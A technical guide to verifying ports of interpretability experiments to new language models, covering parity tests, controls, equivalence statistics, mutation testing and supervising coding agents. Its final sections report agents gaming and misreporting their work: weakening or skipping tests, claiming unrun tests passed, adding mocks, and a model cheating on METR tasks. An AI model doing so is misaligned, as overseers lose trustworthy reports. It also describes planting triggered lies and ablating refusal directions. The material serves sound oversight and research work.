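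The printed results suggest a more specific cause, the rotary embedding. The prompt had three tokens, and just over a third of the logits (34.6%) matched exactly, including all those shown for the first token. In the first layer, the queries, keys and values also matched, and the first difference appeared at the attention output matrix. The rotary embedding would explain this pattern, because it acts between those two points and has no effect at position 0. Transformers keeps the rotary frequencies in a buffer outside the saved weights, and converting the whole model after loading probably rounded them to 16 bits. If so, the two models were slightly different, and comparing their saved weights could not have revealed it.

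### The 64-bit test

TransformerLens forbids agents from dismissing a difference as floating-point noise without evidence, because a small difference caused by a bug can look the same as accumulated rounding error. The easiest way to tell them apart is to rerun both versions at 64-bit precision. According to TransformerLens, this shrinks rounding error by about eight orders of magnitude, while a difference caused by a bug stays about the same size.

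The test works because rounding error depends on the number format. A 32-bit number has 24 significant binary digits and a 64-bit number has 53, so each rounding error is about 500 million (2²⁹) times smaller in 64-bit. A bug makes the ported code compute a different formula from the original, and computing both formulas more accurately doesn't remove that difference.

A wrong ε in a normalization layer is a bug that a 32-bit comparison can miss and a 64-bit comparison can reveal. RMS normalization divides a vector by the square root of its mean square plus ε. If the reference has ε = 0.000001, the port has ε = 0.00001, and the mean square is 1, an output of 3 changes by about 0.000014, well below the 32-bit limit. The difference is still 0.000014 at 64-bit precision, whereas a difference caused by rounding would almost disappear. The bug is not always harmless, because the same mistake changes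 the output by 1.1% when the mean square is 0.0004, which is plausible for an embedding whose values are around 0.02.

Some model code limits how far the difference can shrink. Llama's normalization in Transformers and some softmax calculations convert their input to 32 bits even when the rest of the model runs at 64, so a correct port may keep a difference of around 0.0000001. The agent should search both versions for such conversions before concluding that a smaller drop means a bug. The test also can't find an error that the prompt doesn't trigger.

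### What TransformerLens' verification phases can miss

TransformerLens' verification script automates much of this comparison. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.main_benchmark module* defines what each phase compares. Some phases use HookedTransformer, the library's older implementation, as a second reference:

| Phase | Comparison | Minimum score | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
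| 1 | Unprocessed weights, against Hugging Face | 100% | Errors in weight processing, or on inputs unlike the test prompt |
| 2 | Unprocessed weights, against HookedTransformer, plus hooks and gradients | 75% | A hook that fires but reads the wrong value |
| 3 | Processed weights, against HookedTransformer | 75% | Numerical errors, if the model has no HookedTransformer version |
| 4 | Generated text, scored by GPT-2 Medium | None, with a warning below 50% | Errors too small to make the text less fluent |
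| 5 and 6 (optional) | Weight-processing steps, alone and in combination | None | Errors unrelated to weight processing |

Phases 7 and 8 test image and audio input. Recent architectures usually have no HookedTransformer version, so phases 2 and 3 lack their numerical reference.

Two cases in the TransformerLens log show that a model can pass verification and still have errors. Tencent's Youtu model scored 76.2% in phase 3, just above the threshold, while weight processing was skipping its feed-forward blocks entirely. The score rose to 90% after the agent fixed this. Google's VaultGemma has verified status, but its logits shift by 9.6 in compatibility mode, even with every weight-processing step turned off. The agent excluded phase 3 for this model. An experiment that used compatibility mode on VaultGemma would therefore get wrong numbers.

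For processed weights, the agent should compare log probabilities instead of logits. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* explains that one default step subtracts the mean from the output matrix, which shifts all of a token's logits by the same amount. For example, logits of (2, 0, 1) become (1, −1, 0), but the probabilities stay the same. This step is unsafe if the model then applies a soft cap, because shifting the logits before the cap changes the probabilities.

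Another step removes the mean from everything a block writes to the residual stream. This is harmless if every later layer subtracts the mean anyway, as LayerNorm does, but it failed for the ModernBERT decoder, whose first layer reads the stream without normalizing it.

If the unprocessed model matches the Hugging Face version and the processed one doesn't, the agent can turn on one processing step at a time to find the cause. Processing changes the weights in place, so each attempt should start from a freshly loaded model.

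### Why a tiny checkpoint missed the AFMoE error

The AFMoE adapter shows that a perfect score on a tiny random checkpoint can miss a serious error. The tiny model scored 100% in phases 1, 2 and 3. On the real 6-billion-parameter model, Trinity-Nano-Preview, weight folding changed the logits by up to 30.1 and raised the loss from 2.34 to 10.87. This means the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell from about 1 in 10 to 1 in 50,000. Phases 1 and 2 still passed on the real model because they use unprocessed weights. Phase 4 must have used unprocessed weights too, because it passed, and a model with such a high loss can't write coherent text.

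A normalization layer divides a vector by its typical size to get x̂, then multiplies each number by a learned scale γ. If a matrix W reads the result, folding moves the scale into the matrix:

W(γ ⊙ x̂) = (W diag(γ)) x̂

The two sides are equal, so folding is valid for an ordinary Llama-style layer. According to TransformerLens, the failure comes from AFMoE's extra normalization after each block.

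A scale can't move from one side of a normalization to the other without changing the result. Suppose a block's output is (3, 4) and the scale is (2, 0.5). Normalizing first and then scaling gives (1.70, 0.57). Scaling first gives (6, 2), which normalizes to (1.34, 0.45). Folding can also fail if it misses one of the matrices applied to the normalized vector, such as a router left inside Hugging Face's code.

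Untrained weights hide both kinds of error. Transformers normally initializes normalization scales to one, and multiplying by one changes nothing at any point in the computation. In the example, a scale of (1, 1) gives (0.85, 1.13) in either order. Training moves the scales away from one, so the problem appeared only with the real checkpoint. The agent turned off folding for AFMoE and added a test for it.

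Biases can have the same weakness, because they usually start at zero. A port that drops a bias, or reshapes it for the wrong number of heads, will match an untrained model exactly. The agent can make a tiny checkpoint more useful by changing these values before it saves the model and loads it on both sides:

```python
torch.manual_seed(0)
with torch.no_grad():
    for name, p in model.named_parameters():
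        if name.endswith("bias"):
            p.normal_(std=0.1)
        elif "norm" in name:
            p.uniform_(0.5, 1.5)
```

Some models store a router's bias as a buffer, which this loop doesn't reach. Larger query and key weights also help because they make the attention less uniform.

The tiny model's dimensions should also differ from one another. If it has as many key-value heads as query heads, for example, a test on it won't catch code that mixes up the two. A tiny version of Qwen3.5 could have four query heads, two key-value heads, a head size that isn't the residual stream width divided by the number of heads, and four layers so that it includes both layer types. Even with a well-designed tiny model, the ported code still needs to be run on the trained weights.

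### Making the test fail on purpose

A parity test is only useful if it would fail on a broken port. The FalconMamba test from the sweep failed when the agent hid the model's extra normalization step, which raised the difference above 0.001. An error of 0.001 is ten times the level considered suspicious at 32 bits but below the 0.01 that TransformerLens accepts in bf16, so a bf16 test could have passed without the step. An agent can run the same check for each unusual feature of a new architecture by removing the feature from the port and confirming that the test fails.

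### Test checkpoints with defects of their own

A mismatch can also come from the checkpoint. The sweep found several defects besides the ones in the tiny Llama 4 and GLM-4V models, and most are easy to check for:

| Defect | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Missing output matrix, which Transformers replaces with random values | Google's long-t5-local-base | Load the reference twice and compare its logits |
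| Token IDs beyond the vocabulary | A tiny Nemotron model | Compare the highest ID with the vocabulary size |
| Missing layers and outdated weight names | A community version of Qwen3-VL | Read the list of missing weights that Transformers prints |

This problem also affects long-t5, which is a full-size release rather than a test model. All of its 234 components passed except the output matrix.

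Quantized weights can cause a similar problem. NVIDIA warns that Megatron-Bridge loads 8-bit values without converting them, so the model's loss is at random level but no error message appears. It suggests checking the standard deviation of a weight matrix, which is typically around 13 before conversion and 0.006 after.

### When the reference disagrees with itself

The adapter for Bamba, an IBM model that mixes Mamba-2 and attention layers, matched Hugging Face exactly in a forward pass but generated a different last token. The agent found that Hugging Face's own Bamba implementation gave different values depending on whether it reused cached keys and values or recomputed everything. On the tiny random checkpoint, these values differed by up to 0.019 at the attention layer. The top two logits for the last token were only 0.0027 apart, so a small numerical difference could reverse their order.

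The agent was probably right to conclude that the adapter wasn't at fault, but it compared a number for an attention layer's values with a gap between logits. The spread in the logits at that position would have been a better comparison. A difference of 0.019 is also almost 400 times TransformerLens' usual limit for 32-bit rounding, so Hugging Face's code for stored keys and values might itself have a bug, which the 64-bit test could confirm or rule out.

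Generated text is a poor parity test because rounding can change the top token where tokens are nearly tied, which is common with random weights. A better test gives both versions the same fixed text and compares the logits at every position. If rounding can move each logit by up to δ, it can change the top token only where the top two logits are less than 2δ apart. A different top token at a position with a larger gap needs another explanation.

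### When no trusted reference exists

A new model may have only one implementation, and that implementation may be unreliable. With GIDD, for example, the bridge exactly reproduced the invalid numbers from Hugging Face's version. The agent can still test properties that any correct implementation of an ordinary language model should have:

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Replace a later token | Logits at earlier positions stay the same |
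| Run a prompt alone and in a padded batch | Same logits, within the tolerance |
| Process a text in one pass and token by token | Same logits, within the tolerance |

The third test is especially useful for Gated DeltaNet layers, because Transformers has separate code for processing a whole prompt and for processing a single new token. But a port with a missing embedding scale could pass all three tests, since the same error would appear in every run.

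The loss on ordinary text gives some outside evidence of whether the port is correct. A model that guesses uniformly among Qwen3.5's 248,320 vocabulary entries has a loss of 12.4, so a value near that means something is badly wrong. If the developers have published a loss or benchmark score, the researcher can try to reproduce it. Fluent text is much weaker evidence. Loss can miss errors too. *Prove It's Right*, a tutorial from the chip company Tenstorrent, describes a model in which thirteen normalization layers learned nothing over 3,000 training steps while the loss curve looked normal.

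Under NVIDIA's instructions for Megatron-Bridge, a port passes if the conversion runs cleanly and the model writes sensible text. The instructions also include a round trip, which converts the weights to NVIDIA's format and back. If the first conversion swaps two matrices of the same shape and the second swaps them back, the round trip returns the original weights even though the converted model is wrong.

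Comparing against a second implementation is a stronger check. A serving engine may already have one, although its developers may have copied a mistake from the first implementation. Otherwise, an agent in a fresh session can write a slow version of one layer from the paper's formulas, without access to the port. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong, and the paper may show which.

### When the model is too large for 32-bit precision

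At 32-bit precision, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B takes about 140 GB of memory. TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.tools.model_registry.verify_models` module estimates that phase 1 needs twice the model's memory, because that phase loads the reference and the bridge together. Saving the reference outputs and unloading the reference before loading the bridge avoids holding two copies in memory.

If 140 GB is still too much, the agent can test one layer at a time. It saves each layer's input from a bf16 run of the reference, loads that layer's trained weights at 32 bits in both versions, and gives both the same saved input. Each Qwen3.5 layer takes about 3.3 GB at 32 bits, so even the 64-bit test fits in memory. Using the reference's input for every layer also keeps small differences from building up across layers.

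This method can't detect layers in the wrong order or a missing final normalization. Running only the first four layers tests some of the connections between components and takes less than 20 GB, including the embeddings. The generated text would be meaningless, but the two versions' logits should still match. A full run in bf16 then tests the remaining connections.

The tolerance for the bf16 run should allow for rounding error. On a single layer, the agent can compute a 32-bit result and measure how far the port's and the reference's bf16 outputs are from it. If the port's error is much larger than the reference's, rounding probably isn't the cause. Mixture-of-experts models need a looser tolerance because rounding can change which experts the model selects. For Mixtral at half precision, TransformerLens reports a standard deviation of about 0.002 in the absolute logit error.

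Some projects compare whole outputs instead of single numbers. *Model Correctness Check*, a post on Modular's forum, describes a script with limits for each model on KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. A hidden state that points in the right direction but is twice the correct length has a cosine distance of zero, so the agent should also compare the vectors' lengths. According to the post, contributors calculate the limits by running the script. If a limit is based on the port's own outputs, any bug already in the port would pass the check.

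If the obstacle is time and not memory, a setting faster than full 32-bit precision may be enough. Bergson, a library that computes gradients for individual training examples, has a command that checks whether batching changes them. Bergson's *Numerical Stability* describes how the command tries more demanding settings until the results are stable. It starts with PyTorch's plain attention code, then tries TF32, which stores numbers at 32 bits but multiplies matrices at lower precision, and finally full 32-bit arithmetic. On a model with one billion parameters, a job that took 46 seconds in bf16 took 51 seconds with TF32 and 132 at full precision. TF32 saves no memory compared with full precision, though, and its errors are much larger than ordinary 32-bit rounding errors, so the agent should turn it off for any test that uses the 0.0001 limit.

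## Testing that the ported experiment still measures the same thing

A port can match the reference implementation at every layer and still give a misleading result, because the same measurement can mean different things on different models. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes such a case. The experiment edited activations at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, then compared the effect of adding harmful content to a request with the effect of removing it. The models differed by 1.03 on a score of the asymmetry between these two effects, which made it look as if edits could push Llama towards refusing but not back. At layer 12 the difference was only 0.26. Llama's answer was apparently determined before layer 16, so removing the harmful content there was too late to change it. Both models have 32 layers, so choosing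 the same relative depth would not have prevented the mistake.

A changed result on a new model can reflect a real difference between the models, a coding error, or a measurement that doesn't transfer. Telling these apart starts with experiments whose correct answer is already known.

### Recovering the old result on the old model

The first test is to run the ported code on the old model. The model hasn't changed, so if the result changes, the cause is the new code or its libraries. Usually the agent has introduced an error, though the port may also have fixed an old one, such as a duplicated start token.

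The agent should compare the old and ported code in stages. Token IDs and positions should match exactly, and activations and probe scores should match within the parity tolerance. Next, both versions of the scoring code should score the same saved replies and agree on every verdict. The agent should generate new replies only after these checks pass. The scoring code should be tested separately because small changes to it can have large effects. In Singh (2026), *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, a different rule for extracting answers raised one model's accuracy on maths problems from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same output.

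The agent should compare results prompt by prompt, because two models can have the same average score but differ on individual prompts. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. In 145 of them, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

If the old result is a mechanism rather than a number, it can be hard to tell whether the new code has recovered it. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tried a new interpretability method on GPT-2 Small, using prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier work had found neurons that favour years later than the first one. The new method found features that promote large numbers, but some of the most influential did so almost regardless of the first year. This could be called a success or a failure, so the researcher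 should write down what counts as recovery before the run.

This test can't check code that only the new model uses. Llama 3.1 8B has no experts and no Gated DeltaNet layers, so a port to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B could reproduce every Llama result and still handle both incorrectly.

### Positive controls on the new model

A positive control is an effect the researcher knows is present. If the ported experiment can't detect it, its failure to detect other effects isn't evidence that they are absent.

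A refusal direction is a common choice for steering code. The agent subtracts the average activation on requests the model answers from the average on requests it refuses, and scales the result to a unit vector d. A hook then removes that direction from the residual stream:

h ← h − (h · d) d

If the hook works, the model should refuse less. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that the intervention cut OLMo-3's refusal rate from 25% to zero and left its moral judgements almost unchanged.

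The control can also fail in a correct port. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that refusal directions taken from the end of the prompt were generally not very similar to those taken from the model's reasoning, so a direction from one place may not work at the other. A second, easier control helps. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) found that steering from English into French passed its strictest test on both Qwen3-14B and the mixture-of-experts model DeepSeek-V2-Lite, while steering away from toxic text passed only on DeepSeek.

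Switching to French is a large effect, though, and a port that detects it could still miss a weaker one. To get a better idea of the experiment's sensitivity, the researcher could fine-tune copies of the new model to lie about one topic in 100%, 30% or 10% of cases when the prompt contains a code word. She can then see how rare the lies have to be before the experiment misses them. Planted lies may be easier to detect than natural ones, so this test probably overestimates the experiment's sensitivity.

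A positive control can show that a measurement can't work at a particular token. At the last token before OLMo-3's reply, Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of a known moral direction lay in the space spanned by other moral directions. The values were 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions, which was 0.557. A low value for the refusal direction at that token would therefore not be evidence about whether refusal is related to morality. The measurement probably fails there because activations vary along only about 15 effective dimensions.

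Checking that the outputs of all the model's parts add up to the residual stream also serves as a positive control. The ratio of the sum to the actual value along the refusal direction should be 1. On OLMo-3 it was 3.05, because the code ignored the normalization that this model applies to each block's output. The original check missed this error because it required only a ratio of at least 0.90. The ratio was 0.9999 after the fix, and Reblitz-Richardson now also rejects ratios above 1.10.

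### Negative controls

A negative control is a version of the experiment that should show no effect. For a probe, the agent shuffles the labels and repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of the best layer. If the probe scores 58% with shuffled labels, a score of 60% with the real labels is very weak evidence of an effect.

One shuffled run gives no idea of the spread, so the agent should do several. If k out of B controls have an effect at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

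p = (1 + k) / (1 + B)

Comparing a steering vector with 19 random control vectors can't give a p-value below 5%. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared each steering vector with five random vectors of equal length and reported how much the results varied between them. This is a good check on stability, but five controls alone can't give a p-value below about 17%.

Comparing a steering direction with random ones can overturn a result. In an earlier experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, steering along a "harm" direction flipped 23% of replies between refusing and complying. Reblitz-Richardson later repeated the test and added 20 random directions of the same length. This time the harm direction flipped no replies, while the 95th percentile for the random directions was 61% of replies flipped at half strength and 83% at full strength. A large enough push in almost any direction could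 flip a reply, so flipped replies were not evidence that the harm direction was special.

Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, so Luo and colleagues scaled each vector until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount, measured by KL divergence.

They also found that shuffling labels in steering experiments can produce control vectors that are too similar to the real one. Their steering vector was the average difference between pairs of contrasting examples, and they made each control by reversing a random selection of the pairs. A quarter of the 320 shuffled vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real vector. Four, all with similarities above 0.8, had a larger effect than the real vector, while none of the 320 random directions did. A steering vector's effect may therefore be real even if it isn't larger than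 the effects of shuffled vectors, so the agent should report the similarities next to the p-value.

The controls together narrow down what a changed result means:

| Old result on the old model | Positive control on the new model | Negative control on the new model | Likely meaning of a changed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not recovered | Any outcome | Any outcome | An error in the port, or an old error that the port fixed |
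| Recovered | Fails | Any outcome | An error in code specific to the new model, or a control that doesn't transfer |
| Recovered | Works | Also shows an effect | The measurement isn't specific to the behaviour |
| Recovered | Works | Shows nothing | Possibly a real difference between the models |

Even in the last row, the layer or token position may be a poor match, as in the comparison of Llama with OLMo-3. Repeating the measurement at neighbouring layers would show whether the difference depends on the choice of layer.

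### A second port from the same specification

The researcher can also have another agent write a second port from the same specification, without access to the first. The two ports should agree on token positions, activations and the score of each reply, as well as on the final rates.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested whether programs written separately by coding agents fail independently. Ron and colleagues repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program. Of 69 attempts by coding agents, 48 passed an initial set of 200 tests. Ron and colleagues then ran these 48 on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Using different agents didn't remove the problem, since 87 of the 158 pairs of failing programs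 from different agents failed on exactly the same inputs.

Taking a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this improvement probably came from outvoting one bad program, which had 10,469 failures, over half of the total. Two ports that disagree can't produce a majority, but the disagreement still points to an error or an unclear specification.

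Agreement between agents is weaker evidence because they tend to make the same mistakes. In this experiment, many agents computed the circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing them. Others failed in the same way because a passage about angles was ambiguous. In a port, "layer 16" is just as ambiguous, and two agents could both choose the wrong layer. It is much safer to specify "the output of the sixteenth layer, at the last token of the user's question".

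A fresh review of the existing code takes less work than a new port. *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026), a study of models' confidence, had to correct its first version because every dramatic result came from values that the code had filled in, not from the models. Two independent reviews by Claude found the errors.

### Showing that two rates are the same

Suppose the old model lies on 30% of 400 prompts and the new model on 26% of another 400. The difference is not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the models lie equally often. When both true rates are p and each model gets n prompts, the standard error of the difference is

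SE = √(2p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.3 and n = 400, the standard error of the difference is 3.2 points, so the 95% interval extends about 6 points either way. In the example, the new model's rate could be anywhere from 10 points lower to 2 points higher.

To show equivalence, the researcher first chooses a margin m, the largest difference she would consider unimportant. She then runs two one-sided tests (TOST), one for whether the difference is above −m and one for whether it is below +m, each at the 5% level. Both must succeed, which is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely between −m and +m. With 400 prompts per model, that interval extends about 5.3 points either way, so a 3-point margin is impossible to meet even if the observed rates are identical.

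The required number of prompts follows from the same formula. Both tests succeed if the observed difference is smaller than m − 1.645 SE in either direction. When the true difference is zero, the probability of this is

power = 2Φ(m / SE − 1.645) − 1

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 80% power, Φ must be 0.90, which means m / SE − 1.645 = 1.282. The standard error can therefore be at most m / 2.926, and solving for n gives

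n = 2p(1 − p) × (2.926 / m)²

With p = 0.3 and m = 0.03, n is about 4,000 prompts per model. If the true difference is 1 percentage point instead of zero, n is about 6,500.

Singh uses 0.842 in place of 1.282, which would give about 2,900 prompts. That leaves a 20% chance of failure on each side, so power is only 60% when the true difference is zero. The sample sizes in Singh's tables would need to be about 39% larger to reach 80% power.

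Pairing usually lowers the requirement. If both conditions use the same prompts, only the prompts on which they disagree add to the uncertainty. With q as the share of such prompts and no true difference, the formula becomes

n = q × (2.926 / m)²

For a 3-point margin:

| Prompts with different outcomes | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 42%, as expected from unrelated outcomes at a 30% rate | 4,000 |
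| 20% | 1,900 |
| 12% | 1,140 |
| 5% | 480 |

The median disagreement in Singh's comparisons was 12%, but those comparisons used compressed copies of the same model, and two different models would probably disagree more. Pairing also helps little if the outcomes are mostly random. If every prompt has the same 30% chance of producing a lie, even two runs of one model will disagree on 42% of prompts on average.

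Suppose the old and ported code both run on Llama with 1,200 prompts. On 66 prompts only the old code records a lie, and on 72 only the port does. The port's lie rate is therefore 0.5 points higher (6 / 1,200), with a standard error of about 1 point (√138 / 1,200). The 90% interval runs from −1.1 to 2.1 points, so the rates are equivalent within 3 points. The researcher should still read some of the 138 prompts where the results disagree, because both runs used the same model. If many prompts are variants of one scenario, they are not independent, so she should compute the interval by resampling whole scenarios.

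The researcher has to choose the margin before seeing the results, since a generous one can make almost anything pass. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of model variants and found all ten equivalent at a margin of 0.03 in the loss, but only five at 0.02. None of the 16 equivalence claims that Singh audited had a margin declared in advance. If there is no natural margin, the researcher can report the smallest margin at which the data support equivalence, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. In the example with 30% and 26%, that margin is 9.2 points.

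A difference can also be statistically significant and still within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, found significant differences between the languages for four models, but all were below 5 points, within its 10-point margin.

### Planting bugs to test the tests

The researcher can test whether these checks are strong enough by planting known bugs in copies of the port and counting how many the checks catch. Software engineers call this mutation testing. Each buggy copy is a mutant, a check "kills" a mutant by failing on it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

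Here is an invented example for the Qwen3.5-35B-A3B port, with twelve bugs in separate copies:

| Planted bug | Copies | Caught | Bugs that the tests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook on the wrong layer | 4 | 4 | None |
| Token position shifted | 4 | 3 | A shift that occurs only when thinking is off |
| Experts skipped | 4 | 2 | No adapters on one layer's experts; shared expert left out of a sum |

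The tests catch nine of the twelve bugs, or 75%. With so few bugs, the 95% interval runs from about 43% to 95%, so the list of missed bugs is more useful than the score. Based on that list, the researcher could run the tests in both thinking modes, count adapters in every layer and check that the experts' outputs sum to the block's output. She would then need new bugs for a fair score, because she would have written the added tests to catch the old ones.

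The score also gives a rough estimate of how many real bugs remain. If the same tests had found six real bugs, there would have been about 6 / 0.75 = 8 in total, leaving two. This assumes that real bugs are as easy to catch as planted ones. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites evidence that tests that catch more mutants also tend to catch more real faults. But *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, 2026) studied over 6,000 faulty programs written by language models and found that mutation testing was only slightly better at detecting bugs than measuring how much of the code the tests run. Most faults were easy to catch, and the difficult ones often escaped both methods. The estimate is therefore probably too low.

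Planted bugs make the test more realistic when they are harder to catch. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele (2026) showed a language model the existing tests and asked it for a bug that would pass them, which reduced the compute needed per confirmed bug. A researcher can have an agent that worked on neither the port nor its tests write these bugs.

Even established scientific software often has tests that miss planted bugs. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), the existing tests caught 58.6% of the bugs planted in recently changed SciPy code, 54.0% in Qiskit and only 16.0% in pandas. Many tests generated by language models were also written to expect the buggy behaviour. In one case, the bug reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so the default call raised an error. The model wrote a test that required this error, and the test failed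 once someone fixed the bug.

*Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) found that coding agents, which can run and repair their tests, wrote tests that were no better at catching mutants than those of language models without an agent's tools, because the agents often made a test less strict to get it to run. An agent should therefore write its tests from the specification and run them on the old code before it sees the port.

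The researcher should also include copies without planted bugs, to measure false alarms. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) did this with 65 planted defects and 69 harmless changes. The pipeline's checks stopped 64 of the defects, but its reviewing agent rejected 40 of the harmless changes, mostly because it considered their tests incomplete. At these rates, if one change in ten were defective, only about 16% of the rejected changes would contain a defect of the planted kind. Many of the other rejections may still have been useful, since most of the false rejections by the study's GPT models pointed to real weaknesses in the tests or code.

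None of these studies planted bugs in code that reads or changes a model's activations, so their catch rates are a poor guide to how many bugs a port's tests would catch.

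## Supervising the agent and checking what it reports

Good tests protect a port only if the agent runs them, leaves them intact and reports the results accurately. The researcher can ask for this in the agent's instructions, but also needs checks that work when the agent ignores those instructions.

### What to put in the instructions

Many coding agents read a text file in the repository, usually called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, at the start of each session. For the Qwen3.5-35B-A3B port, the core of this file could look like this:

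```
Reference:    reference/new_model.pt (Transformers, 32-bit, eager)
              reference/old_results.json (original run on Llama 3.1 8B)
Do not edit:  reference/, tests/acceptance/, scoring/, tolerances.yaml
Done when:    `make port-check` passes on a clean copy of the code,
              with no skipped tests
Ask first:    layer or token position; which experts get adapters;
              replacements for missing hook points; any change of metric
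```

The reference entry lists the numbers that count as correct, so the agent can't use its own earlier output as the standard. The protected files are those that determine whether the port passes. The completion test is a command that anyone can rerun, which is safer than letting the agent judge when it has finished.

A person should make the decisions under "Ask first" because each has several answers that run without error but produce different experiments. The agent can still prepare them:

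| Decision | What the agent prepares | What the person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Validation accuracy of a probe at every layer | Whether to keep the relative depth or choose the best layer |
| Experts to train | Parameter counts and memory use for each option | Which option is closest to the original fine-tune |
| Same metric | Old and new metrics on the same saved outputs | Whether the results are still comparable |

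The file should be short. verl-omni's *Editing Agent Instructions* advises contributors to add only what agents can't infer from the code or public documentation, such as which files to change, in what order, and which tests to run. An evaluation cited in *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) found that instruction files raised costs by about 20%. Developer-written files slightly improved success, while files written by language models slightly reduced it.

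Important rules belong in the file that the agent loads automatically. In a study cited in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), agents opened a separate policy file in only 12 of 347 runs when nobody reminded them to.

Mistakes in the instructions can also cause damage. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports that Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match its rules file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Some agents don't point out such conflicts. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), users insisted on something that the repository's documentation contradicted. Codex went along all six times without mentioning the contradiction, while Claude Code never did. If a researcher mistakenly writes that a Qwen model has 32 layers, some agents may accept it. She can ask the agent to list every conflict between the instructions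 and the model's configuration file before it edits anything.

### The TransformerLens rules and the failures they prevent

TransformerLens' *Contributing* guide says that several of the project's conventions came from "recurring failure modes". The project's instructions for agents state these conventions as strict rules.

Agents may not skip a test, or mark it as an expected failure, to make a run pass, because that would leave the bug in place and hide the evidence of it. Some skips are legitimate, such as when the machine lacks hardware the test needs, but contributors have to record the reason and when to turn the test back on. One gap these records show in the project's own testing is that the acceptance tests for HookedTransformer, which some verification phases use as a reference, are all switched off because of a problem with the test system.

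Agents must not dismiss a failing test as "pre-existing", since their own change may have caused the failure. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend software in stages, found that agents usually dismissed a final failing test without checking whether it had failed before. In a port, running all the tests before the agent's first edit shows which ones were already failing.

A third rule forbids agents from claiming that tests passed without running them, and warns that reviewers will rerun the tests. One study cited in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* found that some agents wrote "all tests pass" without running a matching check.

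The ban on dismissing a difference as floating-point noise without evidence, such as the 64-bit test, prevents an agent from explaining a bug away.

In TransformerLens, only the verification program may write a model's status and scores in the registry, so an agent can't enter a score that nobody measured. The only manual edit allowed is adding a new model with every score empty. If a required image or audio score is still empty after verification, the model fails. Restricting edits this way can't protect against bugs in the verification program, such as one that erased scores and was found in the July sweep. In a port, the evaluation script should write the results file and record the code version, model revision and settings in it.

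Tests must load an actual model instead of using a mock, a stand-in that returns prepared answers. A test with a mock can pass even if the port can't load the real weights. Agents seem to need this rule more than people do. In a study cited in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, 36% of agents' test commits added mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits.

Rules this specific are unusual. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found that 49.7% of projects with instruction files have rules about verifying work before declaring it done. But only 4.9% of projects with rules on writing tests forbid weakening a test to make it pass.

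### From written rules to automatic checks

An instruction file provides no way to confirm that the agent followed it (*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, 2026), so a missed rule may go unnoticed. According to *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compliance was 88.3% when a tool called ContextCov turned written rules into automatic checks outside the model, compared with 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt.

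Hugging Face's mlinter turns reviewers' unwritten conventions into automatic checks. In April 2026 it had about 15 rules, each with an explanation of the bug it prevents and an example of the fix. The agent can print both. If a warning is wrong, the agent can suppress it with a comment on that line, but the comment has to give a reason and can't turn off the rule for the whole file. A reviewer can therefore search for these comments and read why the agent suppressed each warning.

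For a port, one rule could flag code that calculates the head size by dividing the stream width by the number of heads, and others could flag hardcoded token IDs or direct calls to a module's `forward` method. These checks match patterns in code, so they can't show whether the twentieth layer is the right one to probe.

The simplest safeguard for the protected files is to keep the originals where the agent has no write access and run the final tests from there.

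### Passing tests without doing the task

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it counted cheating attempts as failures, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. When it excluded those attempts, it estimated 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these estimates robust.

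METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. The same model tied for the best score in SWE-Serve, so a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that an agent will respect the limits of a task. METR also thinks prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, which is a reason to state clearly what the agent may not do.

In *SpecBench* (2026), every frontier agent passed nearly all the tests it could see but did worse on hidden tests that combined the same features. The gap was larger for smaller models. A researcher can hold back a similar test for a port. For example, if the agent's visible tests cover steering, padded batches and turning thinking off separately, the hidden test can steer a padded batch with thinking turned off.

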